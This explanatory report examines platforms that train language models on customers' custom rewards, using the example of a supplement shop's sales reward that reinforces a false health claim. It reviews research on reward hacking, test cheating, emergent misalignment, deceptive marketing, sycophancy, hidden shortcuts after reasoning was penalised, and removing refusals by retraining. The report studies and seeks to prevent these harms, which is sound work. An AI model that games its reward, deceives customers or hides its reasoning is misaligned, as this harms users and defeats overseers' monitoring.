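# Safety obligations of platforms that let customers train their own reward models

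## How a customer trains a model with its own reward on another company's platform

Large language models are programs that produce text. Their developers train them in stages, first on very large collections of writing and later on examples and judgements of good answers. A business that wants a model for a particular job, such as answering shoppers' questions, can pay for a further stage of training. Several AI companies and cloud services now sell a version in which the business supplies its own measure of a good answer, called a custom reward, and the service trains the model to score as high on it as possible. A custom reward can be a piece of code, a set of instructions to a second language model that judges the answers, or a reward model, which is a model trained to predict how good an answer is.

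When a company trains its own product, it chooses the aim, watches the training and releases the result. When a customer trains a model with its own reward on another company's platform, those decisions are split among several firms. If the model later gives advice that injures somebody, each firm can point to a step that another firm controlled, and it is often unclear who had to prevent the harm and who has to pay for it. There is little experience to go on. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls verifiable cases of concrete harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce" and suggests that the difficulty of tracing an injury back to a modification may be one reason.

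### The parties

The base-model developer made the model that training starts from. The platform runs the training service and usually hosts the trained model. The customer supplies the custom reward and orders the training, and the deployer puts the trained model into use. Customer and deployer are usually one business, though an agency could train a sales assistant and then sell it to shops. The person affected by the model may have no agreement with any of these firms.

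Suppose an online shop that sells food supplements wants a sales assistant for its website. It picks a model on a cloud platform, uploads a few hundred questions from old chats, and supplies a reward that gives higher scores to replies likely to end in a purchase. The shop is both the platform's customer and the assistant's deployer. The person affected might be a shopper who stops taking prescribed tablets because of what the assistant wrote, or the shopper's father, who received the supplements as a present and never saw the chat.

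One company can hold several roles, and its roles can differ between models on the same list. Google develops the Gemini models and, in Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, also offers to train them on reward functions that customers define. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs a service for language models called Bedrock. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite, one model from OpenAI and one from the Chinese developer Qwen. Amazon is both base-model developer and platform for Nova, but only the platform for the other two. Microsoft is a platform for OpenAI's models, and its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* covers o4-mini and, with restricted access, GPT-5. OpenAI has held both roles for its own models but is leaving this business and will accept no new training jobs after 6 January 2027, even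 from existing customers.

The training platform doesn't fit neatly into the usual classifications of the industry. Williams and colleagues list seven kinds of actor, from suppliers of computing power to users. They class cloud companies as suppliers of computing power and hosts of models, and a firm that modifies somebody else's model as a "downstream developer". Here, the customer decides on the modification and the platform carries it out. The definition of downstream developer fits the customer better, which makes the platform seem to be only renting out machines. But the platform also designs and runs much of the training, and the division of responsibility depends partly on whether that description is still fair.

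Knowledge, like control, is divided among the parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that developers know the limits and typical failures of their models but not how people will use them, while users know the use but may not know the limits. The supplement shop knows its products and its shoppers, but it probably does not know how easily training on its own reward could undo the base model's earlier training on medical questions.

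### Rewards learned from comparisons

It is often easier to collect judgements about which of two answers is better than to have experts write ideal answers, so many reward models learn from comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual procedure. A model writes two answers to the same question, and a person marks the better one. A second model then learns to give every answer a number, its reward *r*, such that the gap between two numbers predicts which answer people choose. The link between gap and choice is commonly the Bradley–Terry formula:

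probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If answers A and B have equal rewards, the model predicts that people will pick each one half the time. If A's reward is one point higher, it predicts they will pick A about 73 per cent of the time, and if it is two points higher, about 88 per cent. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a question would not change it.

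A reward model of this kind substitutes for the judgment of the people whose choices it was trained on. The shop would probably build something cheaper. Its records show which chats ended in a sale, and a small model trained on them can score a reply from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to lead to a sale. No one who knows whether the replies are true has to review them at any point.

### One step of reinforcement fine-tuning

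Reinforcement fine-tuning uses scores to change the model. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a typical loop. The platform has the model write several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Several platforms use "grader" to mean the code or model that does the scoring. In OpenAI's *Graders*, a grader can be a check for an exact word, the customer's own Python code, or a model that judges answers by following the customer's written instructions, among other types. Customers can also combine several graders with a formula.

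AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* describes how the customer's code takes in the conversation and any reference answer, then returns one overall score, 0.85 in the example. Training uses that score whether the code bases it on a careful rubric or a sales forecast.

Bedrock and several other services turn scores into updates by a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to do mathematics. Its name is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Older methods needed a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate what score to expect for a question. GRPO uses the other answers in the group as the yardstick. The platform collects the scores for one question, subtracts the group's mean from each, and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The result is the answer's advantage:

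advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. It makes every fragment of text in an answer somewhat more likely if the answer's advantage is positive, and somewhat less likely if it is negative. A limit keeps each step small. The default method in *Parameter Tuning*, a settings guide from Fireworks AI, which trains and hosts other developers' models, stops moving a fragment's probability further once it is outside 0.8 to 1.2 times its earlier value. The changed model then generates new answers, and the cycle repeats.

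Group sizes vary. The sample recipe in AWS's *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) with Amazon Nova models* has 4 answers per question, Fireworks AI uses 8 by default, an example in Google Cloud's *Quickstart* has 16, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

The method only compares answers within a group, so it reinforces a poor answer whenever the others in its group score worse, and the model learns nothing from a group with identical scores. The training can also only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. OpenAI tells customers that a model with a success rate of zero on a task will not learn it this way. The same must hold for bad behaviour, so a reward can strengthen a false health claim only if the claim appears among the sampled answers. The base-model developer's earlier work therefore has some effect on how much damage a careless reward can do.

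### The supplement shop's reward

In a training example, a shopper asks the shop's assistant whether its herbal capsules help with high blood pressure. The model writes four answers, and the shop's sales predictor scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The highest-scoring answer says the capsules can replace blood-pressure tablets, which is false and dangerous.

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.29. The table gives the resulting advantages, then the same calculation with a second grader that scores each answer for accuracy and counts for half of the total.

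| Answer | Sales score | Advantage, sales only | Accuracy score | Average of both scores | Advantage, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsules can replace the tablets | 0.9 | +1.37 | 0 | 0.45 | −1.61 |
| Many buyers feel better with them | 0.6 | +0.34 | 0.5 | 0.55 | +0.23 |
| No good evidence, but a popular product | 0.4 | −0.34 | 0.8 | 0.60 | +1.15 |
| Keep taking the tablets and ask a doctor | 0.1 | −1.37 | 1.0 | 0.55 | +0.23 |

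With the sales score alone, training reinforces the false claim more strongly than anything else in the group and pushes hardest against the advice to see a doctor. Nobody at the shop asked for false claims. The score simply had no term for truth. (The exact figures depend on a convention, as *OR Else* (2026) points out for this family of methods. Those here divide the squared deviations by four, the number of answers; dividing by three, as statisticians often do with samples, would bring the first advantage down to about +1.19 and leave its sign alone.)

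With accuracy averaged in, the false claim has the lowest total in its group, and training discourages it. This is an ordinary remedy, and the worked example in OpenAI's guide also adds up two graders at half weight each. But it depends on accuracy having enough weight and on the accuracy grader being right. With these same scores, the false claim would still come out above the group mean if accuracy carried less than about 41 per cent of the weight. And if the accuracy grader had given the false claim 0.25 instead of 0, the claim's total would have been 0.575 against a mean of about 0.569, and training would again have reinforced it slightly. OpenAI and Microsoft both let customers choose a stricter formula that multiplies the scores, so that an answer with zero for accuracy gets zero overall, however well it scores on sales.

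The platform's choice of method also makes a large difference to the shop. Thinking Machines Lab runs Tinker, a service for training open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download under a licence). Its *Tutorial 402* explains that the company subtracts the mean score but deliberately does not divide by the standard deviation, because the division gives outsized influence to questions on which the scores barely differ. The drawback, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that questions the model only occasionally gets right then count for less. Without the division, the false claim's advantage is +0.40 under the sales score and about −0.09 under the average, so the corrected reward discourages the claim less than a quarter as strongly as the old one encouraged it. The strength of the correction can therefore vary between platforms even when the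 reward is the same, and the shop may never learn why.

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. OpenAI warns customers that models in training sometimes do this when another model scores their answers. The sales-only model has hacked its reward if the shop wanted honest selling, but if the shop wanted sales and did not much care how, the model is doing what the shop intended. Outsiders would see the same behavior in both cases, though most people would not blame the shop equally.

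### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

Most versions of this training can include a counterweight. The platform keeps a copy of the starting model, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the copy's, and subtracts a multiple of that distance from the reward. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. The training then maximises

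average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. Without it, Thinking Machines Lab warns, the model may exploit flaws in the reward, lose general abilities or fall into repeating itself.

Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution to this trade-off. In the ideal case, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(*r*/β). Suppose the shop's four answers are the only possible ones, each starts at 25 per cent, and the sales scores are the rewards. The false claim's probability then rises to about 36 per cent with β at 1, and to about 95 per cent with β at 0.1. The penalty limits how far the model shifts towards higher-scoring answers, but doesn't change which answers score higher. It protects least against claims that the starting model already made fairly often, because the new model has to change only a little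 to make them.

Several services let the customer set β or train without the penalty. Thinking Machines Lab leaves the penalty off by default and suggests 0.05 as a starting point. Fireworks AI uses a default weight of 0.001 and offers two other methods that have no such penalty. AWS's sample recipe for Nova sets the weight to zero. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. These firms present the penalty mainly as a way to keep training stable, and it would be a mistake to rely on it to guarantee a minimum level of safety in the model.

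### Preference tuning without a reward model

The same solution led Rafailov and colleagues to a shortcut. If the reward fixes how much more likely an answer becomes, then the change in likelihood also reveals the reward. Turned around, the formula reads

*r* = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a term that depends only on the question

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so the last term, which is the same for both answers to a question, cancels. The language model can therefore be trained directly on pairs of answers, with no reward model and no sampling during training. Training on each pair raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the correction is larger when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. This method, called direct preference optimisation, did at least as well as the longer procedure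 in tests on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

Google sells the technique as preference tuning. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains that the customer supplies questions, each with a preferred and a dispreferred answer. *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*, a post on Google's developer forum, confirms that the method is direct preference optimisation. Anyone checking the customer's aims has to examine these answer pairs, because there is no scoring code to read or grader to test. If the shop marks whichever reply led to a sale as the better one, its preference for sales over truth appears only as a pattern across hundreds of pairs, each of which may look harmless.

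### Where a safeguard can act

Someone could step in at six points between the shop's first enquiry and a shopper reading the answer. The platform is involved at most of them, but it can act only on what it can see.

| Point of control | What the platform must be able to see | What it could notice at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting the customer | Who the customer is, its trade and its plans for the model | A seller of health products wants an assistant that talks to the public |
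| The data | The questions, and any reference answers or pairs, in readable form | Many questions concern illness and medicines |
| The reward | The code or the judge's instructions, or at least the scores for answers that the platform chooses | A false cure scores 0.9 |
| The training run | Sampled answers along with their scores | Claims of cures become more frequent as the average score rises |
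| The finished model | Its answers to the platform's own test questions, before release | The assistant tells a test shopper to stop taking tablets |
| Its use | Live conversations or complaints, with the power to switch the model off | Real shoppers get the same advice |

Platforms differ in how many of these views they have. OpenAI, for example, screens the training files and tests the finished model before it allows deployment. Vetting customers before admitting them is easy with a handful but becomes hard with thousands. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models, which lets customers modify them, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Microsoft does restrict some training, and in May 2026 it released that training for GPT-5 only in what it calls "gated" form.

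How much a platform can see of a customer's reward depends on where the scoring happens. Customers of OpenAI and Microsoft who write Python graders upload the code, which the platform runs without internet access, so the platform can read all of it. Other graders run elsewhere. Google Cloud's example sends the answers to a web address, AWS calls a function that the customer controls, and Microsoft is trying out something similar. In those cases the platform sees only the text it sends and the score it gets back, but it could still test the grader by sending a few answers of its own, including one that recommends a false cure, and checking the scores.

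Microsoft advises customers that a marked gap between the average reward on training questions and on held-back validation questions may be a sign of reward hacking. This check helps with some faults, but it can miss faults in the grader because the same grader scores both sets. The shop's sales predictor would reward false cures in both sets, so the two averages would rise together and the run would look like a success. To catch the fault, somebody has to read the answers or score them by another standard, which is why OpenAI advises comparing a judging model's scores with those of human experts.

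### Duties, promises and voluntary safeguards

A platform is not obliged to act at every point where it could. For example, it could test the finished assistant with questions about medicines. If a statute or the general law of negligence requires this test, the platform has a legal duty to run it. A regulator may then be able to penalize the platform for omitting the test, or an injured shopper may be able to sue, and the platform and the shop cannot simply remove the shopper's rights through a contract between themselves. If the platform has only agreed with the shop to run the test, it has made a contractual promise, which as a rule only the shop can enforce. If the platform runs the test only because it thinks testing is wise or good for its reputation, the test is a voluntary safeguard, and the platform can weaken or drop it when it likes.

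A contract can also change who pays for a loss without changing who owes a duty. In an indemnity, one party promises to cover another's losses from claims by third parties. If the shop has indemnified the platform and the shopper wins a case against the platform, the shop has to reimburse the platform. The indemnity doesn't affect the shopper's claim, and if the shop is a small business with little money, the platform may bear the loss anyway.

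Voluntary safeguards can be thorough, and may well prevent more harm in practice than a vague duty would, but they last only as long as the firm chooses to keep them. OpenAI describes its test of finished models in a guide for customers, and blocks models that fail too often. Once it stops taking new training jobs in January 2027, a shop that wants to train an assistant will have to use another platform, where OpenAI's test will not apply.

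## Experiments: what models learn when the reward pays for the wrong thing

The supplement shop's sales-only reward favoured a false health claim because the example gave that claim the highest sales score. There isn't much evidence yet on whether a shop or a platform should expect a real model to learn to make such claims. The experiment closest to the shop's case is in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). The two Stanford University researchers trained language models to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users, then checked whether the models had also become less honest.

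### Training a model to sell

In the sales task, a model read the Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote two pitches for it. Twenty simulated shoppers, each a small OpenAI model playing a character, read both pitches and picked one. El and Zou then trained the first model to imitate the pitch that most shoppers picked, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand, and discarded the other pitch. This method, rejection fine-tuning, is cruder than the reinforcement fine-tuning that platforms sell, because it ignores how large the winning margin was and never pushes the model away from the losing pitch. A second version also trained the model to predict the shoppers' comments.

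Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches under instructions to stay true to the product description. After training on 1,024 products, each model competed against its original version on 1,024 others. OpenAI's larger GPT-4o then flagged pitches that might count as unfair or deceptive under US consumer law.

| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Pitches flagged before training | Pitches flagged after training |
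|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The paper's abstract reports a 6.3 per cent gain in sales and a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The two figures come from different versions of Llama, and the second is a relative rise, from about 23 flagged pitches in 1,024 to about 27. GPT-4o checked each set three times, and its counts for the untrained Llama ranged from 18 to 26. Qwen's flagged pitches rose more, from about 9 to 15, but its sales barely improved. On their own, these results would be weak evidence that better sales come with more deception.

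The choice of shoppers matters too. The two sample biographies in the paper are of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with shoppers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in town or country, and the link was clearer for Llama. The version trained on comments won 57 per cent of its contests, and its flagged pitches rose from about 25 to 37. The three counts before training did not overlap with the three after.

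The other two tasks gave mixed results. Qwen's social media posts won 57.5 per cent of contests for likes, and the share of posts with a number that was not in the news article rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Llama's posts also won more likes, but they contained fewer invented numbers than before. Both models invented more numbers in campaign statements, though the average rise disappeared with the second kind of audience.

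Real people responded to the pitches much as the simulated shoppers had. Thirty-eight paid participants compared descriptions from the untrained and the trained Llama, and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56 per cent). The test measured how persuasive the descriptions were, not whether they were true.

A sales reward can make a model less truthful even when it is instructed to tell the truth, but the size of the effect varies greatly with the model and the audience. One round of training a model to copy winning outputs puts only mild pressure on it compared with a long run of reinforcement fine-tuning. El and Zou leave GRPO and direct preference optimisation, the methods that platforms offer, to future work.

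### Faults that spread beyond the training task

A bad reward may also cause harm outside the subject it covers. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on thousands of code examples with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Bad behaviour across many subjects after training on a narrow fault is called emergent misalignment. Because the training used example answers, the experiment left open whether a reward, which gives the model only a number, could have the same effect.

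In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI using o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. They trained it by reinforcement learning on questions about code, health, law and car maintenance, with either a grader that rewarded accurate answers or one that rewarded inaccurate answers. They then asked the resulting models 44 unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malice towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

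The models rewarded for wrong answers became more misaligned as training went on, significantly so in many of the subjects. They also became less coherent, so Wang and colleagues measured the last version of each model that gave incoherent answers less than 5 per cent of the time. o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary o3-mini, which suggests that the base-model developer's safety training gives some protection against a customer's bad reward. Safety training gave no such protection when Wang and colleagues instead trained GPT-4o on wrong example answers.

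Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate components, to find which of 2.1 million components in GPT-4o became more active after bad training. One of them responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and turning it down in misaligned models made the bad answers rarer. Their explanation is that a model learns from its pretraining text to imitate many kinds of character. Playing a character who gives bad advice is an easy way to get good at giving bad advice, but the model also picks up the character's other habits. Some of the misaligned versions of o3-mini referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

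Few customers would reward wrong answers on purpose, so it matters more how much accidental error causes misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong example answers, misalignment appeared once about 25 per cent of the health advice was subtly wrong, or about 75 per cent of the code was insecure. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, and it is harder for a platform to filter out. Ordinary human mistakes had much less effect. Training on real people's bad mathematics or on vulnerable code from public projects produced less than 1 per cent misalignment in the versions that stayed coherent. The shop therefore probably has little to fear from occasional errors in its old chats. A reward that consistently favours confident falsehoods about illness looks more dangerous, although none of these experiments tested a sales reward on health products.

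### Cheating on the tests

Reward hacking is easiest to study in programming, because a grader usually runs automatic tests on the model's code and a model can pass them without solving the problem. Wang and colleagues compared two copies of a model in the o3-mini family on the same programming tasks. The copy whose grader did not detect changes to the tests cheated about 80 per cent of the time by the end of training, while the copy with a stricter grader almost never cheated.

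Neither copy gave a misaligned answer to any of the 44 questions. But the cheating copy was more likely to answer confidently when a question needed tools it did not have, and more likely to remove safety checks that got in the way of its goal. A platform that relied on the standard questions would have passed both copies.

Other groups have found broader damage. Taylor and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in models trained on demonstrations of reward hacking in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let models discover reward hacks themselves during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), those models went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety research.

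Anthropic's most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions tell the model that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to cheat, but the training is less likely to turn it into a model that breaks rules in general. Anthropic has since used the technique in training its own products.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and told it about ways to cheat. After 24 steps of GRPO, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. The researchers then averaged ten measures of bad behaviour, including a scenario in which the model could frame a colleague for misconduct. Misbehaviour rose along with the cheating, but models trained with the inoculation prompt scored about the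 same as models that had never learned to cheat. Training on a version of the problems with the loopholes closed also kept misalignment low. However, Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models they tested.

Inoculation prompting requires control over the training instructions, which a base-model developer loses once a customer trains its model elsewhere. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to build the protection into the model beforehand. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses, and the model came to approve of the practice and defended this view in debate. When they let it learn to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. It scored 0.37 to 0.55 on the combined measure across four runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs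 without the documents. Their explanation is that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and bad behaviour that they were meant to break. If the result holds for larger models, a developer cannot easily protect a model against rewards the developer will never see, even when the model seems to have accepted what the documents say.

Better models may not solve the problem either. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* (2026) describes experiments in which exploits learned during reinforcement learning carried over to new tasks and could be taught to other models. The exploits became more common as the models became more capable, even when the models were also improving at the real task. A rising score on the real task therefore doesn't prove that a model has stopped exploiting the reward.

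### What paying customers have produced on a commercial service

Two of the research groups have also acted as customers. El and Zou sent their training data to OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o-mini. The service refused the election job on safety grounds but accepted the sales and social media jobs. The sales model trained only on winning pitches won about 58 per cent of its contests against the untrained model. El and Zou don't report how many of its pitches were deceptive, so the experiment shows that a customer could buy the training and that it worked commercially, but not that it made the model less honest.

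In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) did measure the harm. They used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes that were mostly harmless, except that every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient. In one version, the fish recipes made up 20 per cent of the data. GPT-4o trained on that version gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the user mentioned feeling bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. When the user asked about making quick money "in the maritime industry", 4.3 per cent were misaligned. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness.

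Insecure code produced a stronger version of the same result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, with up to 90 per cent insecure code. On the usual questions, no more than 2.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. But when instructed to answer in Python code, a model trained on only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 31 per cent of the time.

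A platform that tests finished models with one fixed set of questions could easily miss this. For the supplement shop, the test would have to resemble the shop's own chats, with shoppers asking about capsules, symptoms and tablets. The platform can only write such questions if it has seen the training data or knows the customer's trade.

These two groups trained models on example answers rather than a custom reward. Wang and colleagues used a bad grader on a commercial model, but they were OpenAI employees and the model was OpenAI's. Jose and Stastny used open-weight models, as did El and Zou when they counted deceptive pitches. None of them tracked a real customer's model in public use. They counted harmful answers to test questions, so it would take further evidence to show that a customer's model had injured somebody.

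### Mistakes by the model developers

AI companies have also got their rewards wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, days after releasing it, because the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model had done well in routine tests and users in a trial had liked it, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The shop's mixed reward could fail in the same way if the shop later added a measure of customer satisfaction, which could dilute the accuracy score even if nobody changed the accuracy grader.

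*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a second mistake. In a Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who watched only the first figure would have thought the penalty was working. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, because developers read that reasoning to find out what the model is doing.

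Other developers have made related errors. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, reports in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that the graders in some of OpenAI's recent training runs could see the models' written reasoning, which they were not supposed to judge. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a similar error affected about 8 per cent of training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and was at least the company's second such incident. Redwood blames Anthropic's processes more than any single mistake.

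These companies had chosen their own rewards, could inspect everything, and employed people to look for such faults. A shop that buys a training run has none of those advantages. If the platform passes the model's reasoning to the customer's grader, the shop could repeat the Argon mistake with one well-meant line of code that deducts points whenever the reasoning mentions pressure to sell. The platform would be better able than the shop to recognise the problem, provided it checked for it.

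### Defences during and after training

The most direct defence is a better grader. It worked in both comparisons above, where the stricter grader and the closed loopholes kept cheating from becoming established. But someone must first find the grader's flaw, and the customer may not want it fixed if it is profitable.

Because a hosted platform runs the training, it can also filter out harmful examples, mix in examples of safe behaviour, freeze the parameters that matter most for safety or limit how far each update may go. It can do none of this when a customer downloads an open-weight model and trains it on the customer's own machines. Even on a hosted service, these measures have drawbacks. El and Zou cite work by Kaczér and colleagues (2025) in which a penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced emergent misalignment but also made the model worse at its task. The results of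 Dubiński and colleagues suggest that mixing in safe examples can confine the bad behaviour to prompts that resemble the bad data rather than remove it.

Retraining a misaligned model can also leave bad behaviour that standard tests miss. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it further on just 120 examples of secure code. Its rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions fell to 0.1 per cent. Training on correct health advice, an unrelated field, reduced it to 0.5 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues tried the same repair with up to 10,000 harmless conversations, but their models still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the original code. A platform that repeated its usual test after brief corrective training could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

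Inoculation prompting can also leave triggers. In tests by Dubiński and colleagues, instructions that resembled the inoculation prompt set off misaligned answers, even when the instructions meant the opposite. The effect was smaller when the model learned from its own answers or when the training examples included reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually has both features, so inoculation prompting may well work better there than these results suggest.

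A platform with access to the model's internals could also monitor the component linked to dubious characters during a customer's run, and pause the run to investigate if the component becomes more active. Wang and colleagues found that it became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, even though the model's answers to the 44 questions still showed no misbehaviour. It was also more active in the version of GPT-4o they had trained on examples of cheating. Wang and colleagues point out that they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and that a platform inspecting a real run might not.

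### TokenBuncher: making a model hard to retrain for harm

Some customers will want to remove the safeguards, and Microsoft researchers reported in February 2026 that reinforcement learning could remove the refusals from fifteen open-weight models. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that the model's owner applies before any customer gets access. It exploits reinforcement learning's need for varied answers, since a model learns nothing from a group of near-identical ones.

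The usual measure of variety is entropy. At each step in writing an answer, the model gives every possible next fragment of text a probability *p*, and the entropy of that choice is

entropy = −Σ *p* × log *p*

where the sum runs over all the fragments. Two equally likely fragments have an entropy of about 0.69. If one of them has a probability of 99 per cent and the other 1 per cent, the entropy is about 0.06. Feng and colleagues prove that the learning signal can never be larger than a constant times the square root of the model's average entropy. In this small example the ceiling falls to a little over a quarter of its earlier height, whatever reward the customer chooses.

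TokenBuncher uses reinforcement learning to lower the entropy in advance. The owner gives the model harmful requests, 10,000 in the experiments, and rewards it for answering with as little variation as possible, which in practice means with a consistent refusal. On harmless questions, the owner instead rewards the model for staying close to the original model, so that ordinary answers keep their variety. Feng and colleagues first tried a simpler method that reduced the entropy directly, without reinforcement learning, but it generalised poorly to requests the model had not seen.

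The second part of the method deals with an attacker who makes some progress anyway. When the model answers a harmful request, TokenBuncher gives about 99 per cent of the probability to the safe next fragment and spreads the rest at random over all the others. Those other fragments almost never appear in normal use, but an attacker who pushes probability away from the refusal makes them more likely, and the model begins to produce nonsense.

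Feng and colleagues tested the method on three open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, against four kinds of reinforcement learning. They then measured how often the models gave harmful answers to two standard sets of harmful requests.

| | Harmful answers, first set (HarmBench) | Harmful answers, second set (StrongREJECT) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, after the attack | 43–57% | 68–86% |
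| TokenBuncher, after the attack | 0–1.3% | 0–1.9% |

Four earlier defences, designed mainly against training on harmful examples, did far worse. Their best result on the first set was 26.5 per cent. TokenBuncher also remained effective when the attacker trained for longer or rewarded variety directly.

The protection had little effect on legitimate customers. Scores on two mathematics tests and a test of general knowledge changed by between −2.6 and +2.4 points, and the share of harmless requests the models answered fell by 2 to 3 percentage points. Feng and colleagues also trained one protected model on ordinary tasks, using examples for a number puzzle and rewards for school mathematics. It learned about as well as the unprotected model and kept its resistance to attack afterwards.

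The defence depends on which harmful requests the owner included. When the attacker used requests wrapped in invented scenarios and role-play, about 14 per cent of the answers were harmful. Adding a tenth of these requests to the defence brought the figure back to 0.5 per cent or less, but an owner can do this only after learning what the attackers use. The defence is also weaker against an attacker who starts with harmful example answers, although the model loses much of its general ability in the process. The defence is still unproven on the large commercial models that many platforms offer. For an open-weight model, it has to work before release, because the owner cannot update copies that people have already downloaded.

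TokenBuncher would probably do very little in the supplement shop's case. It reduces the variety of the model's answers only when a request looks harmful, and a shopper who asks whether herbal capsules help with high blood pressure is asking an innocent question. The model would still write four different answers, and the shop's sales score would still rank the false one first.

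## OpenAI and Microsoft: screening the data and testing the finished model

OpenAI and Microsoft both screen a customer's data before training and test the finished model before the customer can use it. They look mainly for content that is harmful in itself, such as hate speech or encouragement of suicide, which a supplement shop's assistant is unlikely to produce. OpenAI has described its checks more fully than Microsoft. It is now closing its training service, and training with custom rewards has almost certainly ended already, so the shop in this example is assumed to have trained its assistant there in early 2026, when OpenAI still accepted new customers.

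### Access and graders

Rejecting a harmful project costs a platform least before training starts. OpenAI's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning does not mention verifying organisations, although the company may have checked customers when they opened their accounts. To start a job, a customer had to supply a training file, a test file, a grader and the name of the base model. These requirements included nothing about the customer's trade or its plans for the model, so OpenAI would have had to infer these from the data and the grader.

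Customers who wanted a model to judge the answers had to choose from OpenAI's list of nine of its own models, ranging from the small GPT-4.1 nano to o3. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* tells customers to use a separate OpenAI model as the judge. Customers also could not call another company's model from their own Python graders, because those graders had no network access.

The code also had to be smaller than 256 kilobytes, which is far too small for a reward model built from a language model. But the shop's sales predictor could have been a list of phrases, each with a weight learned from old chats, which would fit easily. The shop could also have told a judging model to score each reply by how likely it was to end in a purchase. Either way, OpenAI would have held the complete reward and could have read it, yet its guides describe no screening of graders. The grader is the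 clearest evidence of what a customer wants from the training. A simple check for health businesses that reward sales and ignore accuracy would probably have flagged the shop.

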